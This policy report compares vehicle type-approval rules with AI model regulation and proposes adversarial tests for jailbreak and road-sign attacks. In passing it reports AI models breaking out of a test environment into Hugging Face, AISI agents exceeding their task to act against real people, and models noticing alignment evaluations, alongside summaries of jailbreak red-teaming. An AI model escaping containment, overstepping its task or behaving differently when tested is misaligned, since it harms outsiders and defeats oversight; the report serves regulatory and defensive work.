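An approval from one country is valid in the others that apply the regulation, so a manufacturer might look for the most lenient authority. To prevent this, the regulation requires each authority to upload its methods, including the minimum performance it expects for each requirement, to a shared database before it grants its first approval. Other authorities have 14 days to comment, and if they can't agree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation. American states that regulate AI separately have no such arrangement.

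### What the new regulation on automated driving adds

The UN forum has since written a broader regulation for cars that can do all the driving. It voted for the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will become binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It will not apply to ordinary cars, whose drivers have to watch the road at all times.

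A manufacturer will need a safety management system, which the authority will audit much as it audits the CSMS. It will also have to submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving, it will have to show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible evidence. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

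The safety case is better than a list of risks because it has to support a conclusion about the whole system. Every entry in a list can be correct even if the list leaves out altered signs. With a safety case, a reviewer can ask which evidence shows that the car handles signs safely and whether that evidence covers altered signs. The reviewer still has to think of the question, but the manufacturer can no longer reply that its documents are complete.

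The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed explanation of this provision. Under that proposal, the test scenarios depend on the driving function, its operational design domain and the situations in the safety case. Tests can take place in simulation and can go to the edge of the domain or beyond it, so an inspector could test a driverless car in a situation that its manufacturer had excluded.

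GlobalAutoRegs summarises two proposals from SAE, the engineering society behind the levels of driving automation, which differ somewhat on the authority's role. The first would let the authority identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for additional tests, which would close the gap that let the first of the three manufacturers escape. The second describes the purpose of confirmatory testing as verifying that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate. An authority that read its role this narrowly would be back to repeating the manufacturer's tests.

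Some details remain unsettled. In a September paper, Britain pointed out that several of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. A workshop for authorities and manufacturers on applying the rules first met in October.

The European Union had already combined the two approaches in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which contain performance requirements and tests. According to their preamble, on EUR-Lex, automated driving systems are so complex that manufacturers must supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The rules thus add process duties to product tests, while Regulation 155 does the reverse.

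### The case for approving processes

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in an influential 2003 article. A regulator can prescribe the technology companies use, set a result they must achieve, or require them to plan how to deal with a risk. Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning duties work best when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure results.

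Attacks on cars and AI models meet both conditions. Manufacturers use different sensors and classifiers, and developers combine safeguards in different ways. Successful attacks are also too rare, or too well hidden, for a regulator to rank companies by how many they suffer.

Threats change faster than regulations. UNECE's members agreed on Regulation 155 in 2020, five years before researchers showed that text on a sign could mislead vehicles controlled by vision-language models. A test protocol from 2020 would not have included such signs, but a duty to keep the risk assessment current covers them without amendment, provided the manufacturer follows the research.

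The company also knows far more about the product than an outsider can learn in a few weeks. Wang and colleagues could only partly explain why most stickers failed against production cars, but the engineers who trained the classifiers could have investigated the cause directly.

Product tests also have weaknesses, especially when companies know the procedure beforehand. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. An auditor who interviewed engineers and read design documents might have discovered this.

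The best evidence that planning duties can change results comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In 2007, Lori Bennear published a study of 14 American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce these chemicals. Among some 31,000 plants, those with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases more than the others. That is encouraging for process regulation, but American factories also have to report their releases every year, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working. Nobody publishes a comparable annual figure for how well a car or an AI model resists attack.

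Regulation 155 has affected what manufacturers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet the rules. An authority can therefore keep a product off the market by examining processes and documents. But this isn't evidence that approved cars are harder to fool, and there appears to be no published comparison of how well cars resist altered signs with and without the regulation.

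### The case against

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main American car industry group, argues that regulating processes "does not establish a safety performance floor". It says the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved, and that a third-party review adds another person's judgement without removing the problem. The group was commenting on a parallel set of global rules for automated driving, intended for countries such as the United States that have no type approval. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists much the same contents, including a safety management system and a safety case.

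The criticism is valid but incomplete. Two manufacturers can both comply with the same certified procedure for rating risks, even if one decides that stickers on stop signs need a month of testing and the other decides they need none. A rule that the car must start braking at least 40 metres before an altered stop sign would hold both to the same standard.

The group represents the manufacturers that would have to comply, and its proposals are not entirely consistent. It supported adopting the global rules but objected to several ways of checking the product. It considers the comparison with a careful human driver currently impossible to measure, and it suggests that an audit of the manufacturer's testing might replace the authority's confirmatory tests because an audit would be less burdensome. If process checks set no minimum standard, replacing tests with another process check would leave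 the regulator with even less evidence about the car.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has a stronger point about expertise. It claims that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the rules envisage. Some authorities may be more capable than the industry suggests, but under the Italian staffing rules an inspection team could easily lack someone who understands the classifier. An inspector without that knowledge can check whether a document exists and whether the right manager signed it, but can't tell a serious test of altered signs from a superficial one. The company then learns that it can pass the audit with a well-presented document.

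Letting the company choose what to test is the more serious weakness for adversarial robustness, because better inspectors do not fully solve it. An inspector who understands classifiers well can still spend two days repeating tests the company selected. The regulator also has to require tests that the company did not choose, such as attacks from a mandatory list or tests the inspector selects.

Some governments nevertheless want to extend process regulation. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited "AI Management System" for vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, but would not require product-specific AI tests or a new approval for every model update. This is a sensible way to handle software that changes every few weeks, but without any product-specific tests, the regulator would depend even more on the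 manufacturer's choice of attacks.

### What AI developers have to do

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models produce two main documents. A framework, roughly equivalent to the CSMS, sets out how the company assesses risks and decides which to accept. A model report applies the framework to one model, like the documents for a vehicle type. Developers send both to the European Commission's AI Office and must normally submit the model report by the time they release the model.

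This closely resembles the paperwork for Regulation 155, but the AI Office issues no certificate and the developer does not have to wait for a decision. The Commission's enforcement powers apply mainly after release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers register with the state under New York's RAISE Act, but no inspector decides whether their models are robust. Illinois will come closest to the company audit in Regulation 155, though developers will hire their own auditors and won't need a certificate to release a model.

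Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company sets the standard, judges its own compliance, and can change the standard. Such frameworks have sometimes led to costly decisions, such as Anthropic's refusal to release its Mythos model to the general public. But no outside authority could have used the framework to force Anthropic to withhold the model.

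| Rules | Who approves the product before release | What the company receives | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval authority | Company certificate and type approval | The authority, by refusing approval |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Approval authority | Type approval | The authority, by refusing approval |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Nobody | No certificate | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can restrict access afterwards |
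| California's SB 53 | Nobody | No certificate | Nobody, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, although developers must register | No certificate | Nobody, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Nobody | An independent audit each year | Nobody |
| Voluntary frameworks | The developer | No certificate | The developer |

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because they can be liable for breaking them. Suppose one developer promises that its safeguards will withstand six experts for three months, while another promises "appropriate protection against misuse". If six experts defeat both within two months, the first developer has broken its promise, but the second can argue that it hasn't. A lawyer would probably advise the first to remove the figures. Car manufacturers have less opportunity to do this because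 Annex 5 comes from the regulator and they can't shorten it.

The EU code is somewhere in between, because it sets the list of systemic risks but lets the developer decide which attackers to plan for.

### Adapting the procedure for a general-purpose model

If Regulation 155 were applied unchanged to the hypothetical model, the developer would get a certificate for its processes, then document its safeguards and test results. Inspectors would confirm that each safeguard was running and repeat a few of the tests. If the developer had tried only single-message jailbreaks in English, the inspectors would probably confirm its good results, and nobody would have tried a long conversation or another language.

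The regulator could fix much of this with its own version of Annex 5, a list of attacks that every developer must test against, however the developer rates their risk. For this model, the list would include a universal jailbreak, a criminal using a stolen approved account, and instructions hidden in a file. The regulator would need to update the list more often than UNECE updates its annex, and should keep the catch-all phrase for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

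It should also reserve part of the testing time for attacks that the inspectors choose themselves. If they have ten days, they might spend five repeating the developer's tests and five on attacks that do not appear in its documents. The repeated tests show whether the developer reports its results honestly, and the new ones show whether it tested the right attacks. Inspectors would then be more likely to test an attack if the developer had left it out, which reverses the incentive in the example of the three manufacturers.

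A full approval for every version would be slow. At Italy's maximum of 17 days, counted as working days, each approval would take about three and a half weeks, so a developer that released a new version every six weeks would spend more than half its time waiting. A company certificate is most useful here because the regulator could rely on the certified process for small changes and require the full tests when a model becomes much better at hacking or the developer replaces a major safeguard.

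Deciding whether the authority should be able to refuse a release is harder. If an authority refuses to approve a car, the manufacturer loses sales, but drivers can buy another car. If it holds back a model that finds software flaws, banks may be unable to repair those flaws before a criminal with a different model finds them. But a fine after release does little for a bank that has already lost its customers' money to someone with a jailbreak. The authority would also need staff who could judge the safeguards, or its refusals would be little better than guesses.

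Conditional approval would avoid some of the disadvantages of both. The developer could immediately offer the model's hacking abilities to vetted organisations, such as the bank, while the authority tested the public service. Until the tests were complete, the public would get the model with those abilities blocked. The authority would then decide how widely to release these dangerous abilities, and releasing them too widely or too narrowly would do less damage than making the wrong decision about the whole model.

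Companies that build on the model raise a further problem. In October 2026, Britain and its approval agency discussed whether an authority could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicles that use it, as it already does with some other parts. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the expected benefits as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. The drawbacks include suppliers withholding information from the vehicle manufacturer and uncertainty about who is legally responsible.

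The same arrangement would suit a general-purpose model. An authority could test the hosted model's resistance to jailbreaks once, and the company that makes the bank's assistant could use the result. That company would still have to test its own tools and permissions against hidden instructions. For that it would need the developer's figures on how often such instructions succeed, so the approval should require the developer to share them.

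## Writing a test that puts the claim under attack

An authority that tests products as well as auditing companies still has to design the test. A crash test can repeat one procedure for years, but attackers change tactics, so testing a robustness claim requires an adaptive attack, which testers design with knowledge of the defence and revise after each failed attempt. Vehicle regulators have little experience of this. The EU's rules for AI models call for adversarial testing but don't define a passing result.

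### What car tests leave out

Vehicle authorities often test perception, but with ordinary objects. In the tests of automatic emergency braking under UN Regulation 152, cars are driven towards other vehicles and dummy pedestrians and cyclists. New cars in the EU must also tell drivers the speed limit, and the approval test includes a drive on public roads. The result is the share of the distance over which the car gives the correct limit, so a single misread sign hardly affects it. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates new cars, runs some pedestrian tests in the dark and gives points to cars that recognise conditional limits, such as those that apply only in rain. None of these procedures appears to include a sign designed to mislead the car.

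A 2024 American rule on automatic emergency braking comes slightly closer to a test under attack. In one of its tests, the car must drive over a steel plate, of the kind used to cover roadworks, without braking hard. Radar can mistake the plate for an obstacle. But the plate is the same for every car, and nobody adjusts it when a car passes the test.

China probably comes closest to being a national exception. Its mandatory cyber security standard, GB 44495, prescribes technical tests of the vehicle itself, whereas Regulation 155 relies mainly on processes. But the Chinese tests cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, so they would also miss an attack that uses a sticker.

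This gap may exist because the risk is low. No known crash has involved a crafted pattern, most published sticker attacks failed against production cars, and there are simpler ways to stop a driverless taxi, such as using a traffic cone. A regulator with a limited number of test days has good reason to use them to test how cars respond to pedestrians at night.

Another is that nobody was required to look for these attacks. Regulators and rating programmes choose many of their scenarios from accident statistics, and an attack that investigators mistake for an ordinary error never enters those statistics. The safety standard excludes deliberate attacks, and the threat list in Regulation 155 does not mention road signs, so a manufacturer can ignore attacks on road signs and still pass.

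The evidence that attacks on cars are rare is stronger than the evidence that cars resist them. In road tests, production cars from two brands registered fake signs in 97% of runs. An authority could learn much more from a few days on a test track, but none seems to have published results from such tests. Most likely, attacks are rare and nobody has had to find out how well cars would withstand them.

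If the gap exists because the risk is low, it is no precedent for AI, because criminals already misuse AI models. If it exists because nobody had to look, it is a warning that such tests do not develop without a requirement. AI developers attack their own models, unlike most car manufacturers as far as the public record shows, but AI developers also choose the attackers and decide what counts as a pass. Under either explanation, an AI regulator should write the test into the requirement. For cars, a sensible first step would be to survey popular car models to find out whether a mandatory test is worth its cost.

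### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", but it sets no pass mark. A developer whose testers find a jailbreak in ten minutes meets the testing duty if it documents the result, although it must then deal with the risk.

According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice mentions benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies among its evaluation methods. Of the three, only red teaming involves someone trying to defeat the safeguards. Developers set their risk tiers in advance, so they cannot easily relax the standard after seeing the results.

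During development, providers following the code run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated and need not meet its detailed quality rules. They carry out a full assessment before release and again after certain changes, but they need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". This exemption suits slow-changing risks better than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak test from six months ago covers only the attacks that testers knew then.

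The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip them if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

Outsiders will see little of this. CSET points out that developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A bank choosing between two models may therefore be unable to compare how well their safeguards resisted attack.

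### The first months of enforcement

In August 2026, the Commission gained powers that include obtaining access to a model where necessary to evaluate it, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission could therefore send its own testers to attack the hypothetical model.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Besides sending the August requests for information, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on the models. According to Mätzler, it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It does not appear to have announced an attack test of its own or penalised a developer for weak safeguards, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't.

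Staffing may be the main constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they asked the Commission to copy Britain, which pays technical staff unusually well and recruits from the AI companies.

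The office also depends on developers for information. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. An authority that cannot rely on being told about incidents has more reason to run its own tests.

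### Government testers in America and Britain

In the United States, testing is voluntary. The main civilian tester is CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit includes agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

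Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but little influence. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable days before the government forced them offline in June, but its results apparently played little part in that decision. It has about $15 million in funding this year, and its British counterpart has almost six times as much. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban either had exceptions or did not last.

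The centre's independence is also a problem. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The centre also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it might hesitate to publish a result that would help a foreign regulator restrict an American model.

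The classified tests under the June executive order are even harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that the work be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

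Congress's audit office, the GAO, instead posed as an ordinary user in four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots initially refused, but the testers then obtained information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the models, and the information may add little to what a library offers. The method is still worth copying, because a developer cannot prepare for a test it does not know is under way.

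Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but developers let it test models before release, and it publishes much of what it finds. Its tests measure different things, which a requirement should keep separate. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI switched off the classifiers and tested whether the model would attack outside systems without permission during simulated hacking exercises (UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). That test measures the model's own conduct. Measuring how well the safeguards would stop the criminal in the second running example requires a test with them switched on.

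### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The simplest way to test safeguards is to collect known jailbreaks and run them all against each new model. Anyone can then repeat the test, compare models and notice when an update reopens an old weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of this general kind. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

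A fixed list of jailbreaks becomes misleading once the developer can train against it. Suppose a new classifier blocks 998 of the 1,000 jailbreaks on a list. It scores 99.8% whether it has learned what makes a request dangerous or only what those 1,000 requests look like. An attacker who rewrites the request after a refusal will soon discover which one it learned.

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that first appeared to work. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Defences for image classifiers have a similar history going back to the 2010s, so a fixed set of altered road signs would be just as unreliable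 a test for the family car.

The pattern also appears in newer commercial models, although these resist attacks far better. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful goals, and a majority vote of three AI judges checked each apparent success. The models resisted most attacks, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Fixed disguises almost never worked, so a test that used only those would have found almost no failures in either model.

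Keeping the list secret solves part of the problem. Gray Swan, a security company, does this to keep its questions out of training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models but much less useful for judging the risk from someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

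### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

Random testing can support a strong claim about ordinary use. Suppose an authority draws 3,000 requests at random from those that customers send to the hypothetical model, and none gets a dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.001, so the authority can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

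The limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as the sample. Suppose one customer request in a million has an odd phrasing that always defeats the safeguards. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a request. The authority would almost certainly report no failures, and its limit of 0.1% would be correct, but a criminal who found the phrasing would succeed every time. Similarly, 3,000 drives past ordinary stop signs don't test how a car responds to a stop sign with a sticker on it.

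Replacing the ordinary requests with jailbreaks does not fix this. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 jailbreak methods with 100 requests each, the authority has sampled only 30 methods. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the share of methods that work is about 10%, and even that assumes the 30 were chosen at random from all the methods attackers might use. Nobody can draw such a sample, because some of those methods have not been invented yet.

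An authority could instead count teams of attackers. If six comparable expert teams each spend three months on the model and all fail, the chance that a seventh would succeed could still be as high as 39%. Bringing that upper bound below 10% would take 29 failed teams. No authority could afford that for every model, so expert tests will always depend partly on judging how good the testers were.

Once somebody has chosen the sticker, statistics are more helpful for the car because the authority can repeat the same approach. The claim in the earlier example was that the car brakes in time in at least 99 of 100 approaches to an altered stop sign. A car that fails 3% of the time would pass a single run of 100 about one time in five. Requiring 299 approaches without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but a car that only just met the claim would fail that test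 95% of the time. The authority has to decide whether it is worse to pass a car that doesn't meet the claim or to fail one that does, and it should announce the number of approaches beforehand.

### How long experts need to break a model

AISI's finding that jailbreak times rose from minutes to hours is based on two models released six months apart, which Xander Davies of AISI compared in *State of Jailbreaks*. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than seven hours, an improvement the UK government puts at roughly 40-fold.

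Part of that increase may come from how it was measured. The testers defeated the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes do not include the time it took to invent. Davies calls time a rough metric. He also found large differences between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to defeat and others about five hours. More capable models were only slightly more robust, and he attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. A regulator therefore cannot assume that jailbreaks will disappear as models become more capable.

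Newer results do not continue the steep rise. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. According to Penligent, a security company that summarises OpenAI's account, these jailbreaks worked for long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skill intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

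These times are not directly comparable, because the testers improve too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders make progress, so six hours against a 2026 model may represent a stronger defence than seven hours against a 2025 model. Still, the figures show that a small expert team could defeat leading safeguards in less than a working day, far short of the three months claimed for the hypothetical model.

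Testers with a smaller budget can reach a different verdict on the same product. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's, because FAR.AI published in July, after OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI found, and its testers may have had less time or skill. Anyone who reports that a model "held" should state how hard the testers tried.

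### A test that the product could fail

The table turns the two example claims into tests. The figures are invented.

| | Hypothetical model | Family car |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Six experts whom the authority chooses and the developer cannot veto | An expert in machine learning whom the authority chooses, with a print shop and a test driver |
| What they know | Published information for two months, then a full briefing on the safeguards for the third | Whatever they can learn from a car of the same type |
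| What they may use | 1,000 ordinary accounts, 2 million prompts and any method that needs no stolen account | Six months, specialised equipment and printed material on at most a tenth of the sign |
| What counts as success | One method completes more than 2 of 20 secret hacking tasks, and a second tester can repeat it | The car brakes late or not at all in at least 2 of 100 approaches |
| When the test stops | After a confirmed success, or when the time or prompts run out | After the 100 approaches with the best sticker the expert has produced |
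| Who sees the result | The authority and developer see everything; the public sees the effort and the outcome | The same |

The claim for the model covers only attackers with published information, but the testers receive a briefing in the third month on how the safeguards work. Real attackers may learn this from a leak, and they can take years, so the briefing also partly makes up for the testers' shorter schedule. A successful attack in the third month would not disprove the claim as written, but it would show how much the claim depends on secrecy. The authority should therefore report the results from before and after the briefing separately.

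The test needs a precise definition of success, as the dispute over Fable 5's alleged jailbreak showed. The hacking tasks should run on an isolated test network, where success depends on whether the program works. The threshold of more than two tasks follows the reasoning of OpenAI, which is less concerned about jailbreaks that unlock only one task. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required would rise rapidly if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one.

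Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which a regulator could adapt. The grade combines four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers could find or obtain the method

The first two factors suit a pass mark well. The fourth does not, because a jailbreak scores zero on that factor if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted tester is keeping it confidential. Both will often be true in an official test, so the product would look safer because experts had tested it in secret. The authority should leave the fourth factor out of the pass mark and record the hours the testers needed.

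A rule about repeat attempts is just as important. Suppose the testers have a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak in each round, and the developer may make a small change and try again after each failure. Even if the changes have no effect, the developer has a 92% chance of passing at least one of five rounds. The authority should publish the number of rounds, and the version that passes must be the one on sale. After AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times, and The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version.

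The public can learn the result without learning the attack. The bank would learn a great deal from a statement like "Six experts failed for two months, then succeeded nine days after a briefing", while a criminal would learn very little. OpenAI already publishes a summary of its safeguards report and keeps the full version, with details that could help attackers, internal. The weakness is that OpenAI alone decides what the summary contains.

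### Objections to a mandatory test

Critics can reasonably expect any test in a regulation to go out of date. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest hacking exercise to date, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). That exercise measured ability with the safeguards off, but a list of hacking tasks for a jailbreak test would go out of date just as quickly. The best reply is to specify the attacker's time, access and skill in the regulation and let the authority replace the tasks each year, since six experts testing in 2028 will use the methods of 2028.

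Developers may also train their products to pass a particular test. Secret tasks and testers who choose their own methods make this harder, but neither helps if the product detects the test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. AI models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the newer model may have been less aware of being tested, or may only have mentioned it less often. Covert tests from ordinary accounts, like the GAO's, offer some protection against gaming by either the developer or the model.

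Leaks are a more serious objection to testing models than to testing cars. An official test produces a proven method of misuse, and if a universal jailbreak leaked, anyone could use it until the developer blocked it. Regulators can reduce this risk by telling the developer immediately and storing the method on isolated computers. Skipping the test would leave the same weakness for a criminal to find, so the objection is strongest when several developers share a weakness that none can fix quickly.

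Testing AI agents can also endanger outsiders in a way that a sticker test on a closed track does not. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs the exercises. By 1 October, it was ready to resume most of its testing (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). A mandate should therefore specify how testers contain the model as well as how they attack it.

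The shortage of testers is probably the hardest objection to answer. A test by six experts over three months takes 18 person-months. The chairs of the EU code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face its strictest duties. If ten companies each release four major models a year, testing them all would occupy 60 experts full-time, far more than the EU's 36-person unit could supply. If each company instead had one full test a year and shorter tests for its other releases, the full tests would need only 15 experts. Licensed private testers could add capacity, but testers have a reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays them, so the authority should assign testers to developers.

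A pass can also create false assurance, because customers may read it as proof that a model is safe when it shows only that certain attackers failed to break it within a certain time. The same criticism applies to Euro NCAP's stars, which do not guarantee that nobody will die in the car. Authorities can reduce the problem by publishing the attackers' hours, access and knowledge with every pass. Without a mandatory test, customers would usually have to rely on the developer's own description of tests it had designed.

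## Responding when a weakness is found after approval

A car that passes its tests in spring can have a serious weakness by autumn because somebody has published a more effective sticker designed to fool its vision system. With AI models this can happen within days of release. Approval rules therefore have to cover who watches for new weaknesses after approval, how quickly the company must act, and when an authority may take a product away from its users. Vehicle regulators have long experience of this, but the US government had no comparable procedure for AI in June 2026, when it forced a widely used model offline over a reported jailbreak.

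### What Regulation 155 requires after approval

Under UNECE's regulation, a manufacturer's duties continue until the last car of a type is off the road. During that time, the process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer monitors continually for attacks and new vulnerabilities. It has to include cars already sold and be able to detect attacks from their data and logs, while respecting drivers' privacy.
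2. It ranks what it finds by risk and deals with anything that needs a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
3. At least once a year, it reports the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirms that its protective measures still work.
4. The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to correct measures that have stopped working.
5. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the company's cyber security management system. This reopens the approval of every vehicle type that relied on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw those approvals too.

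UNECE does not define a reasonable timeframe. The final sanction is also too severe for most problems. An authority would be unlikely to threaten a manufacturer's whole range because one model misreads altered stop signs. Withdrawing an approval also stops new sales but does not repair cars already on the road. The regulation contains no recall procedure, so recalls depend on other laws.

Monitoring detects hacking better than it detects stickers on road signs, because an intruder in a car's network may leave traces in its logs, while a car that misreads a stop sign records an ordinary drive. A manufacturer could still collect useful evidence of altered signs if it planned for it. If 40 cars in a week reported that a speed-limit sign at one junction disagreed with their maps, the map might be out of date or somebody might have altered the sign, and a photograph from one of the cars would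 probably show which. For stop signs, each car could report when its driver braked to a halt where it had detected no sign, and the manufacturer could look for places where several drivers had done so.

### The Jeep recall

The 2015 Jeep hack happened before Regulation 155 existed, in a country that does not apply it. The case shows how slowly a company may act without a deadline.

FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, gave the regulator a chronology. In January 2014, an outside tester found that some of its cars' radios accepted commands from unauthorised sources through a port left open by mistake. The radio supplier immediately began working on a fix, and new cars had the main improvements from July 2014. Owners of older cars had to wait until July 2015, 18 months after the discovery.

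The company released a free software update on 16 July and described it as a product improvement. Two security researchers had meanwhile shown that they could control a Jeep remotely. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received their report on 20 July, a date it recorded when it opened an inquiry (NHTSA, 2015). A magazine published the story the next day, and NHTSA asked the company to turn its update into a formal safety recall. On 23 July, the mobile network operator blocked the open port nationwide, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by owners. The company announced the recall that day, but still maintained that the vulnerability was not a legal defect and said it was acting out of caution.

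The recall put FCA US's progress on public record. According to the company's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), it had dealt with 38% of the 1.4 million vehicles by its first report in October 2015. The share rose to 68% in January and 80% in July 2016, a year after the recall began, leaving about 280,000 vehicles still to be dealt with.

NHTSA also checked the remedy and looked for other cars with the same weakness, according to its *ODI Resume* (2016). It reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article, and confirmed none of them. It closed the inquiry in January 2016 because the remedies appeared to have removed the vulnerabilities that could let a remote attacker affect vehicle controls.

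### Treating a vulnerability as a defect

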